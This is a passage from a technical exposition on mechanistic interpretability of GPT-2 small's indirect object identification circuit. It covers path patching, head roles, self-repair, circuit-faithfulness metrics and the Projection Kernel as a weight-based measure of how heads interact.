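1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a counterfactual prompt, and store every head's output on both. Wang and colleagues' counterfactual keeps the sentence but uses three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing in the prompt singles out one answer.
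2. Run the original prompt again with every head's output frozen at its stored original value, except that 8.6 gets its output from the counterfactual run. The MLP layers and layer normalisation recompute as usual. Store the queries that the name movers would form from this altered stream.
3. Run the original prompt a last time, replacing only the name movers' queries with the stored ones. Everything downstream of them recomputes freely. Measure how far the logit difference has moved.

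Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks indirect routes, where head 8.6 changes a third head, which then changes the name movers. If the logit difference drops in step 3, the model was using 8.6's direct contribution to those queries. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The procedure has a simple relation to the earlier head's exact share of a score. Leaving aside MLP layers and the change in normalisation, the patch changes the later head's score at source $s$ by

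$$\big(h_d^{E,\text{new}} - h_d^{E,\text{orig}}\big)^{\top} W_{QK}^{L}\, x_s .$$

The patch therefore replaces head 8.6's contribution to the score on the original prompt with the contribution its counterfactual output would make. If the head wrote the same vector on both prompts, the patch would change nothing, no matter how much that vector adds to the score.

Wang and colleagues' measurements differ from the algebra in two more ways. They counted a path as direct even if it ran through MLP layers, so their direct effects can include more than the matrix product describes. They also patched the queries of all the name movers together, so their map links a head to the name movers as a group. A strong result for 8.6 does not show how much of its effect went through any one name mover.

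### From the second "John" to "Mary"

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit's heads act at the positions of "went", the second "John" and the final "to".

At "went", previous-token heads record that the token before was "John". At the second "John", induction heads use that record in their keys to find "went", while duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Both kinds of head write a signal that the name has occurred before. At "to", the inhibition heads (Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject) attend to the second "John", with an average attention of 0.51, and read this signal through their values. They write it into the stream at "to", where it enters the name movers' queries and makes them attend less to "John". The name movers attend mainly to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59,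 and copy it.

| Role | Heads | Position where they act | Where they mainly attend | What they feed | Circuit's logit difference without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | keys of induction heads | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | values of inhibition heads | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | values of inhibition heads | 0.97 |
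| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | queries of name movers | 0.24 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | output | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | output, against "Mary" | 4.07 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | output, mostly when name movers are missing | 0.81 (without the name movers and six of these) |

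The last column comes from runs in which Wang and colleagues had already replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output. The circuit loses most of its performance without its induction heads, whereas Song and colleagues found that larger models answer ordinary IOI prompts about as well without theirs. But in Wang and colleagues' runs, no head outside the circuit could supply the missing information.

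Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 fit their roles only loosely. Their attention patterns are blurred, and path patching showed that they influence the inhibition heads through the keys instead of the values. Wang and colleagues suspect that these three heads amplify the signal from the other duplicate-token and induction heads.

Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so Wang and colleagues tested the heads' roles separately. To check that name movers copy names, they passed the residual stream at each name through a head's OV matrix and then to the output, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, it was in the top five 98% of the time when the sign of the OV matrix was reversed. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also behaved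 as induction heads on repeated random tokens.

They also looked for the second induction algorithm, which works through queries and is possible in GPT-2 because of its position embeddings. Patching the induction heads' queries at the second "John" had no significant effect. Patching their keys at "went" identified 2.2 and 4.11, the two heads that attend most strongly to the previous token on random text. So on these prompts the model uses the key-composition algorithm.

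### What passes between the heads

The inhibition heads could work by reducing the name movers' attention to the name "John" or to the position where "John" first appears. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by replacing the four heads' outputs with their outputs on altered prompts. Swapping the first "Mary" and "John" reverses the position signal but keeps "John" as the repeated name. Replacing both names with random ones keeps the position signal but makes the name signal irrelevant. The table gives the logit difference for each combination.

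| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six numbers, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is 1 or −1 for the original or reversed position, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, an unrelated or the reversed name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. It also seems to be relative position, because lengthening the start of the sentence while keeping the distance between the two "John"s left the logit difference unchanged.

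The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues gave those heads outputs with altered positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they altered the inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, it fell by less than 8% as much. Induction heads would normally copy "went", but the circuit uses their output as a pointer to where "John" was.

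Comparing weights could not have produced this account. The weights are the same at every position, so they cannot show that the duplicate-token heads matter at the second "John" and the inhibition heads at "to". An overlap between what an induction head writes and what an inhibition head reads would not show that a pointer passes between them on these prompts. Weight comparisons also don't show which heads matter for the task. Most earlier heads in GPT-2 small write something into any later head's query subspace, but only four produced a significant drop when Wang and colleagues patched the name movers' queries.

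A norm such as the Composition Score also doesn't show the direction of an effect. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 raise the logit difference through the inhibition heads' values but appear to lower it through the same heads' keys. A signed analysis of the weights can recover some of this information about direction, as the copying test does for the negative name movers, but only for a head that acts directly on the output.

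### Testing the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole in three ways, all using mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over the three-name prompts from the same template. This removes information about which name is which but keeps what those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the whole model's. With every head outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, or 87% of it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a 13-head circuit without the negative and backup name movers came within 0.1. Leaving out heads that push against the right answer can make a circuit seem more faithful.

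Completeness is a harder test to pass because it requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. They stayed similar when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or all the heads in a role. But a greedy search, which added heads to the removed set one at a time to maximize the gap, found sets that left the circuit's and the model's logit differences 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several roles, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

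The third test, minimality, checks for unnecessary heads. For every head in the circuit, once a suitable set of other heads was removed, removing that head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. For some heads, the change was barely more than 1%.

None of these tests examines the links between heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that the IOI circuit consists of particular connections, but Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads, which leaves every connection among the remaining heads in place. Measured faithfulness is highly sensitive to such choices. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of keeping extra connections on a copying task in Pythia, a family of open language models. Keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, instead of only the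 selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The 87% for IOI is therefore evidence about which heads matter, while the evidence for the links comes from path patching each route.

The MLP layers are outside the circuit, and Wang and colleagues left them intact. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit explains how information moves between positions when the MLP layers are working normally.

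If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, a second mention of "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues confirmed this prediction by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day", which raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

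### Heads that compensate for missing ones

Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, much less than expected given that these heads write the answer. When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching after the removal, other heads had become the main contributors. They labelled eight of these backup name movers, choosing them somewhat arbitrarily by an effect of more than 2%. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, while the others include heads that attend equally to both names or mainly to "John". Negative name mover 10.7, which had lowered the logit difference before the removal, now raised it slightly.

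Researchers call this self-repair, and it undermines the obvious way to measure a head's importance. Let $D$ be the loss of performance from removing one or more heads. For two heads,

$$D(a,b) = D(a) + D(b) + I(a,b),$$

where $I$ is the part of the joint loss that neither removal shows alone. If $b$ can stand in for $a$, both separate losses are small and $I$ is large. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect researchers estimate by patching a component includes such interactions with other components. In the IOI circuit, this makes some heads invisible and inflates the importance of others.

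Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used the interaction to search for backup heads. They measured the effect of removing each head, both with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing three other heads instead of the name movers did similar damage but did not expose the backups, so the response is specific to losing the name movers.

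On Gong and colleagues' prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To stop the backups from responding, they then froze them at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups do compensate for part of the loss. Layer normalisation could instead explain the backups' increase, since removing a head's output rescales everything else in the stream. But with the scale held fixed, about 80% of the backups' growth in importance remained.

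Whether these heads are dormant beforehand is disputed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating heads already oppose the name movers in the intact model and that removal merely releases them. They paired each IOI prompt with one in which the names had changed places, and moved the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their values on the prompt ($\lambda = 1$) to their values on its partner ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much every later head supported the right name. If a head switches on only after a loss, its support should stay flat and then rise. A head that responds all along should give a straight line,

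$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in layers 10 and 11, and seven of them followed such a line. All seven slopes were negative, so these heads supported the right name more as the name movers supported it less. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127. Head 11.10 first gave a curve, because it was responding to the name movers largely through 10.7. Its response became a line when they also controlled 10.7.

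This makes a strong case for 10.7. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this head suppresses the token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers are gone. The case is weaker for the backup heads, because their slopes are small and the experiment left the third name mover, 10.0, untouched. Gong and colleagues' figures fit neither extreme, since the backups contributed something before the removal and about three times as much after it. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that their results do not rule out heads that become active only under ablation.

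The experiment also compared the slopes with the weights, using a version of the query Composition Score between the name movers and each of the ten later heads. This score ranked the later heads in nearly the same order as the size of their slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The key and value scores had no such relation to the slopes. This makes sense if the later heads use the name movers' output to decide where to attend. It is a good result for a weight-based score, but it comes from only ten heads, and the score could not have shown that the slopes are negative.

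### The counterfactual and the metric

The measured size of a link depends on what the researcher replaces the head's output with. In the experiments on position and name signals, replacing the inhibition heads' outputs with ones from a prompt with random names in the same positions lowered the logit difference by 1.10. For the same heads and original prompts, using outputs from a prompt with the first two names swapped lowered it by 4.54. The three-name counterfactual disrupts both signals, so it is suitable for finding heads but not for learning what information they send.

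Mean ablation is no more neutral. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a name mover's average output usually lies about halfway between its outputs on a prompt and on the partner prompt. But the average fell outside the range between those two outputs for 40% of pairs with head 9.6, compared with only 8% with head 9.9. The results of mean-ablating the two heads are therefore not quite comparable.

The direction of patching also matters. Wang and colleagues put counterfactual outputs into a run on the original prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that this tests whether a component is necessary, while putting original outputs into a counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient, and that the two tests can disagree. One reason is that a name mover with a working backup is hardly necessary, even if it normally supplies the answer.

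The logit difference metric cancels anything that raises both names equally, so a head that makes the model expect a name, without favouring either, would score zero and be left out of the map. Probability would detect such a head, but it exaggerates effects near a threshold. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the two metrics on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that probability attributed considerably more of the effect to the last token of the subject than logit difference did.

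### How stable the circuit is

Wang and colleagues report averages, and single prompts can differ from them a great deal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard computed the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, input by input, for IOI and for a task about comparing years. On the year task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. With that much spread, an average over 200 prompts would still be accurate to within about 4%, but it would be a poor guide to any one prompt.

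Automated methods also add noise. Many of them estimate each connection's effect from gradients to avoid patching thousands of connections one by one, and Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded the mean. When they resampled the prompts and reran the whole procedure, two circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either, on average across three tasks and three models. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the problem by weighting the gradient at each step by how far the activation moves in that step, which suggests that some of the reported instability comes from the measuring method.

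The wording of a prompt can also change the circuit. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each prompt separately and found that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M use different circuits for different templates, on IOI and two other tasks. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for two groups of templates shared almost no connections. But Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed circuits fairly little, with an overlap of 80%, probably because they averaged over a whole set of prompts before extracting a circuit, which hides differences between individual prompts. Wang and colleagues also averaged, over 15 templates and both name orders, and Franco and colleagues have since found that GPT-2 small's IOI circuits group by name order.

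Circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying from five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that a discovery method picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. They did not test IOI, where changing the template also changes the order of the names and so may change the computation.

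Later work supports the original findings about the strongest heads. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched each head's output at the last position on 30 pairs of prompts and again found 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 as the main positive heads and 10.7 as strongly negative. Chen and colleagues recover the main links between roles from a single forward pass, without patching. The roles of these heads are therefore a more reliable standard for judging weight-based scores than any exact list of connections. However, a score may correctly identify an interaction between two heads that had too little effect on these prompts to be included in the circuit.

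## The Projection Kernel: testing subspace overlap against the IOI circuit

The heads in the IOI circuit have known roles, so researchers can check whether a comparison of weights picks out the same heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran this check on the Projection Kernel (PK), which measures how much two subspaces overlap. Like the Composition Score (CS), PK compares the directions one head writes with the directions a later head reads, but it doesn't account for how strongly either head uses each direction.

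### Principal angles

Two planes through the origin of ordinary space always share a line. The first principal angle between them is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other, so here it is zero. To get the second, one sets the shared line aside and compares only directions perpendicular to it, which gives the angle at which the planes cross. Subspaces with $m$ dimensions have $m$ principal angles, and one finds them by repeating this step. PK is the sum of their squared cosines:

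$$\text{PK}(S, S') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i .$$

It runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to $m$ for identical ones, so the maximum in GPT-2 small is 64. If every angle is either 0 or 90 degrees, PK is simply the number of dimensions the two subspaces share. (Song and colleagues' subspace matching score is the cosine of the first principal angle alone, between the heads' 10 strongest directions.)

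Computing PK does not require a search for the angles. One takes a set of perpendicular unit vectors $u_j$ that span what the earlier head writes, and another set $v_i$ that span what the later head reads. PK is then the sum of all the squared cosines between them, which makes it easy to compare with the squared Composition Score:

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i,j} (v_i \cdot u_j)^2, \qquad \text{CS}^2 = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j\, (v_i \cdot u_j)^2 .$$

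CS differs from PK only in the weights $p_i$ and $q_j$, each direction's share of its matrix's squared strength. If both heads used all 64 of their directions equally, CS would be $\sqrt{\text{PK}}/64$ and the two measures would rank every pair of heads identically. The rankings differ because real heads use some directions much more strongly than others.

### Two pairs that the measures rank in opposite order

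Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose an earlier head writes $e_1$ with strength 10 and $e_2$ with strength 1. We will compare two possible later heads.

| What the later head reads | CS | PK |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ with strength 10, $e_3$ with strength 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| $e_1$ with strength 1, $e_2$ with strength 10 | 0.14 | 2 |

The earlier head's strong direction has a share of 100/101, and its weak direction has a share of 1/101. In the top row, the later head reads only one of these directions, $e_1$, but it is the strong direction for both heads, so $\text{CS}^2 = (100/101)^2$. In the bottom row, the later head reads both directions, but each is strong for one head and weak for the other, so $\text{CS}^2 = 2 \times (100/101) \times (1/101)$, or about 0.02.

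The right ranking depends on what the earlier head usually reads. If its input is spread evenly, the top pair passes much more, because the strengths multiply to 100 along $e_1$, compared with 10 along each direction for the bottom pair. But if on real text the earlier head mostly reads input that it writes along $e_2$, the top pair passes almost nothing, because its later head does not read $e_2$, while the bottom pair still passes 10 units for every unit the earlier head reads.

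Since real input is not evenly spread, Yamagiwa and colleagues object that CS lets a few strong directions dominate. They found that for many of the pairs with the highest CS in GPT-2 small, most of the squared score came from the largest 10 to 100 of its 4,096 terms. PK's total built up much more gradually.

This is a good argument against trusting the strengths, but it does not show that equal weights are right. PK doesn't depend on the input either, and it gives full weight to directions that a head hardly uses. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how evenly heads spread their strength across dimensions. On average, heads effectively used fairly close to the full 64, but some used noticeably fewer, especially in their output weights.

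A clearer advantage of PK is that the standard preprocessing that alters CS scores barely changes it. This preprocessing folds layer normalisation's learned scaling into the weights that read the stream, and removes the mean from the weights that write to it. Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each of queries, keys and values, before and after this step. With PK, 57 of the 60 pairs stayed on the list, compared with 16 for CS, which kept only one of the 20 query pairs. TransformerLens, a software library widely used in this kind of research, applied the preprocessing by default when loading a model until 2026. Two researchers who compute CS for GPT-2 small with different versions of the library could therefore get largely different lists of interacting heads.

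### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream overlap to some extent. Because rotating both together leaves PK unchanged, one can treat the first as the first 64 coordinate axes. The first 64 columns of a random rotation matrix then span the second, and PK is the sum of the squared entries in that matrix's top-left 64 by 64 block. Every column has length 1, so a squared entry averages 1/768, and 4,096 of them add up to 5.33. Yamagiwa and colleagues also worked out the variance, which is harder because the entries of a rotation matrix are not independent:

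$$\text{mean} = \frac{m^2}{d}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{2m^2(d-m)^2}{d^2(d-1)(d+2)} .$$

With $m = 64$ and $d = 768$, the standard deviation is about 0.11. A normal distribution with this mean and variance closely matched the PK values of 100,000 simulated pairs.

Comparison with random subspaces is a poor significance test for PK, because the subspaces of trained heads tend to overlap far more than random ones do. A PK of 6 would be six standard deviations above chance. But Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared weights of the same type, such as one head's queries with another's, and PK averaged 7.65 over all pairs of heads and all four types. That is more than 20 standard deviations above the random mean, so nearly everything in the model would count as significant. A likely reason is that the stream's activity is concentrated in some of its dimensions, and heads learn to use those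 dimensions whether or not they pass information to one another.

Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against treating the random distribution as a null hypothesis. The distribution of real PK scores was visibly different from the random one even for the closest type of pairing, earlier values with later outputs. They suggest that a proper test would need a baseline computed from the model's own weights, and nobody has yet supplied one for PK.

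They use the random reference more modestly, to compare types of pairing. There are 16 ways to pair one head's query, key, value or output weights with another's. The PK distributions were furthest from random for outputs paired with later queries, keys or values, for weights of the same type, and for queries paired with keys. Most pairings that have no direct role in the computation, such as values with later outputs, were close to random. So PK does reflect the model's structure, at least when averaged over thousands of pairs.

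### PK and CS on trained heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues reran Elhage and colleagues' experiment on a public two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. They picked out the two strongest previous-token heads in the first layer and the two strongest induction heads in the second, and subtracted the average score of random matrices. For keys, PK was large only for the links from the two previous-token heads to the top induction head. CS found just one of those links and also gave relatively high scores to many other pairs.

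PK gives a cleaner picture, but in it the second induction head has no strong link to either previous-token head. This induction head may do induction only weakly, or it may get its information in some other way. An intervention could distinguish these possibilities.

In GPT-2 small, PK and CS agree closely over all pairs of heads in different layers, with rank correlations of 0.885 for queries, 0.844 for keys and 0.866 for values. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations drop to −0.251, −0.109 and 0.186. Yamagiwa and colleagues take this to mean that the measures behave differently where scores are high, which is where researchers look for interactions.

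Part of the drop comes from how they selected the pairs. A pair that doesn't qualify on one measure must score high on the other to be included, which lowers the correlation. If the scores followed a normal distribution with an overall correlation of 0.87, this selection alone would reduce it to roughly 0.2. The result for values is about what this effect would produce. The results for queries and keys are lower, which suggests a real difference, as does the finding that many pairs in the top 3% by CS alone have small PK scores.

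Yamagiwa and colleagues drew wiring diagrams for PK and CS, with a line for each of the 20 highest-scoring pairs for queries, keys and values. In the PK diagram, some query lines link inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and to backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6, and some key lines link previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads. The CS diagram has fewer links from previous-token heads to induction heads, and none from 8.10 to the name movers or their backups. Many of its lines start from early-layer heads with no known role, and some run from layer 1 to layer 11.

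The value lines are hard to interpret even with PK. Only one joins two heads with known roles, 10.0 and 11.3. Yamagiwa and colleagues count 11.3 as a backup name mover, but Wang and colleagues list eight backups that include 9.0 and not 11.3.

The diagrams also list the tokens whose output vectors lie most within the subspace each head writes to. In later layers, these lists are often easy to interpret: 9.4 has personal pronouns, 8.5 has punctuation such as question marks, and 10.6 has many words about politics. The lists alone don't establish that 10.6 makes political words more likely. When Yamagiwa and colleagues ran the model on a large collection of web text and added up which tokens each head made more probable, they got no meaningful interpretation. They point out that most contexts are unrelated to a given head's top tokens, so carefully chosen prompts might work better.

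### Finding the circuit's heads from the weights

For a numerical comparison, Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and tested whether high-scoring pairs contain labelled heads. Each point in the ranking of pairs has a precision (the share of the heads so far that are labelled) and a recall (the share of all labelled heads that have appeared). The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one, because a quarter of the heads are labelled.

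| Route into the later head | PK | CS | Simple-CS | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.328 |
| Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 | 0.359 | 0.323 | 0.269 |
| Values | 0.289 | 0.215 | 0.305 | 0.409 | 0.428 |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.265 | 0.303 | 0.356 | 0.342 |

CS does no better than chance for queries and values. PK does better than CS on all three routes and has the best average, but for values it comes fourth of the five.

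Simple-CS helps to show that PK outperforms CS on this test mainly because PK ignores the strengths. Simple-CS applies the CS formula directly to the earlier head's output weights and the later head's query, key or value weights, instead of to the full OV and QK matrices, so it keeps the strengths but takes them from fewer matrices. For queries, this change raises the score only from 0.227 to 0.245, while dropping the strengths altogether raises it to 0.446.

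Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are general-purpose measures of how similar two matrices are, and their results raise doubts about the test itself. Both allow for any rotation of the stream. If one rotated a head's output weights so that it wrote only in directions the later head ignores, neither score would change. They therefore cannot measure whether one head reads what another writes, yet both beat PK clearly for values. They also put more links between labelled heads into their wiring diagrams: 22 of 60 for linear CKA and 19 for Procrustes similarity, compared with 18 for PK and 3 for CS. (Random pairs would give about 4.)

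These two measures probably do well because they favour late layers, where labelled heads are more common. In the last three layers, 13 of the 36 heads have a label, so any measure that favours those layers has an advantage in this test. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that the two measures' diagrams consist of dense connections among late heads and miss relationships that involve early ones.

The test is based on whether a head belongs to a group of known heads, so a pair of labelled heads counts in a measure's favour even if no information passes between them. For example, pairing a name mover with a duplicate-token head would count as much as pairing it with an inhibition head, although only the second pair matches a link in the circuit.

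The labels also come from running the model on particular inputs. Most are from Wang and colleagues' study of IOI prompts, and Yamagiwa and colleagues added 12 of the 36 from attention patterns on repeated random tokens. A head that matters only for some other task has no label, so a measure that correctly finds its interactions scores lower. Yamagiwa and colleagues accept that CS and the other measures may capture relationships missing from the IOI labels.

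A more direct test would check where the known links fall in the ranking. The circuit has four inhibition heads and three name movers, which makes 12 possible query links. Yamagiwa and colleagues report only one of these, from 8.10 to 9.6, among the top 20. But Wang and colleagues patched the name movers' queries as a group, so we don't know how many of the 12 links the model uses. A fair test would need to path-patch each pair separately.

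### Heads with the same job, and two other models

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested whether heads with the same role use similar subspaces, by comparing queries with queries, keys with keys and so on. These comparisons measure similarity rather than communication, but they bear on Song and colleagues' proposal that all induction heads read from one shared subspace. The evidence that induction heads use similar subspaces is strong. Only 15 of the 10,296 pairs of heads consist of two induction heads, so a random ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.0015. Ranking pairs by how much their keys overlap gave a PR-AUC of 0.685 with PK and 0.066 with CS.

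PK does less well for other roles. Its average over all roles and all four types of weight is the highest, at 0.047, but induction heads account for about 70% of it. Procrustes similarity does better for name movers, and CS does better for previous-token heads. Heads with several functions also complicate the results, because the test gives each head only one label. For example, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are among the ten heads that behave most like induction heads on random tokens, but the test counts their similarity to induction heads as an error.

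The latest version of the paper repeats both tests on BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. Ruochen Zhang and colleagues had already labelled some of the models' heads by role, and Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled more. As in GPT-2 small, PK was the best measure or close to it for detecting labelled heads with queries and keys, but it did worse with values, where linear CKA beat it in BLOOM and CS beat it in Qwen2.

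In the test of heads with the same role, PK had the highest average PR-AUC in both models, 0.027 in BLOOM and 0.032 in Qwen2. On ROC-AUC, another common measure of ranking quality, it scored slightly below Simple-CS in BLOOM and CS in Qwen2. Yamagiwa and colleagues give more weight to PR-AUC because pairs with the same role are rare.

The Qwen2 result needs some care because the model uses grouped-query attention. Each layer has 14 heads with their own queries but only two sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. Yamagiwa and colleagues gave every head a copy of the weights it shares. Two heads that share a set therefore have identical key subspaces and a PK of 64, whatever their functions are. The model has 1,008 such pairs, all tied for first place in the ranking by keys.

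Ten of the 36 possible pairs of induction heads are among those tied pairs. A straight line from the start of the precision-recall curve to the end of the tie already gives an area of 0.14. The scores for induction heads' keys were 0.145 for PK, 0.142 for Procrustes similarity and 0.141 for linear CKA, so nearly all of each score seems to come from the tie. The same applies to values. In this model, only the comparisons of queries and outputs are much use for judging PK. PK leads on both, with 0.027 against 0.007 for CS on queries, and 0.006 against 0.003 on outputs.

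Qwen2 also uses rotary position embeddings, which complicate PK less than CS. The rotation changes the QK matrix that CS depends on, but it acts only after the head reads from the stream, so the subspace the head reads is the same at every distance.

Yamagiwa and colleagues list not modelling layer normalisation as a limitation, but it also matters less than one might expect. PK hardly changed in their preprocessing experiment, which covers the learned scaling and the subtraction of the mean. The remaining step divides the whole stream by a single number, which cannot change the directions in it.

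### Head 4.7

In PK's diagram for GPT-2 small, many lines meet at head 4.7, which Wang and colleagues' circuit does not include. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured this with two scores. The inlet score takes each earlier head's output, finds the later head that best matches it, and credits that later head with the PK of the match. The outlet score instead credits the earlier head that best matches each later head. Head 4.7 had the highest inlet score of any head for values and the highest outlet score for keys. Its values overlap with what many earlier heads write, and its output overlaps with what the keys of many later heads read.

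They then ran the model on repeated random tokens to see what head 4.7 does and found that it tends to attend to its own position. They call such heads identity heads. A head that attends only to its own position moves nothing between tokens. It applies its OV matrix to the vector already there and adds the result, so 4.7 could be rewriting what earlier heads wrote at a position into a form that later heads can use as a key.

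The evidence that head 4.7 plays this role is thin so far. On average, it gives its own position only 0.358 of its attention, compared with more than 0.9 for the clearest identity head, 0.3. No one has reported removing 4.7 or patching its output to see whether the later heads depend on it. The inlet and outlet scores also don't correct for layer. A head in layer 4 can receive from 48 heads and send to 84, while a head in layer 1 can receive from only 12. Yamagiwa and colleagues tried dividing by the number of candidates but decided against it because it inflated the inlet scores of early heads.

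BLOOM offers some support. Two of its identity heads, 5.2 and 6.3, also rank high as hubs, and 6.3 has by far the highest outlet score for keys. Yamagiwa and colleagues left Qwen2 out of this analysis because its shared keys and values produce many ties.

This is a good use of a weight-based measure. PK singled out a head that no one was looking for, and running the model then gave a first idea of what the head does. Finding it would not have improved PK's score on the benchmark, because 4.7 has no IOI label and every link to it counts as a link to an irrelevant head.

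### Links missing from the diagram

PK does not detect the circuit's links from duplicate-token and induction heads into the inhibition heads, which is an important gap. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that PK is small between the outputs of duplicate-token or induction heads and the keys of an inhibition head. These links do not appear even when the diagram shows the top 30 pairs for each route.

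However, in Wang and colleagues' circuit these links run mainly through values, so keys are mostly the wrong place to look. Only heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 worked through keys, and Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled none of them as duplicate-token or induction heads. A small PK for keys is therefore not a serious failure. It is more serious that the top 20 value pairs include no link from a duplicate-token or induction head to an inhibition head. A researcher who had only this diagram would miss the step that gives the inhibition heads information about which name was repeated.

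Some of the missing links may pass through MLP layers, as Wang and colleagues' path patching allowed. PK compares only what the first head writes with what the second reads, so it would miss a signal whose direction changes between the two heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that PK cannot fully account for what the model computes because it ignores these layers.

Like any comparison of weights, PK also cannot show where in a sentence a link operates. Yamagiwa and colleagues give the example of the inhibition heads, which change the name movers' queries at the final token. The diagram's link from 8.10 to 9.6 is consistent with this, but a reader would need to know the circuit already to see that.

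Narrow links may also explain the gaps. The inhibition heads receive information about which position or name to avoid, and this may need very few directions. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small share exactly one direction and are otherwise unrelated. Their PK would be about 6.2, because the shared direction contributes 1 and the other 63 dimensions contribute about 5.2 by chance. That is nearly eight standard deviations above the average for random subspaces, but below the average of 7.65 for trained heads when comparing weights of the same type. PK counts all 64 directions equally, so it can easily miss a single direction that carries an important signal.

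## From inhibition heads to name movers: a channel of one or two directions

The Composition Score (CS) of whole matrices did not reliably pick out the pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 small, so Merullo and colleagues used the singular value decomposition to split the earlier head's matrix into parts and scored each part separately. They then tested the best-scoring parts by running the model.

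### Scoring one direction at a time

The decomposition writes a head's OV matrix as a sum of 64 parts. Part $j$ reads one direction of the stream, $b_j$, and writes one direction, $u_j$, with strength $\sigma_j$. Let $R$ stand for the later head's matrix, which for query composition is its QK matrix transposed. The CS of a single part is then

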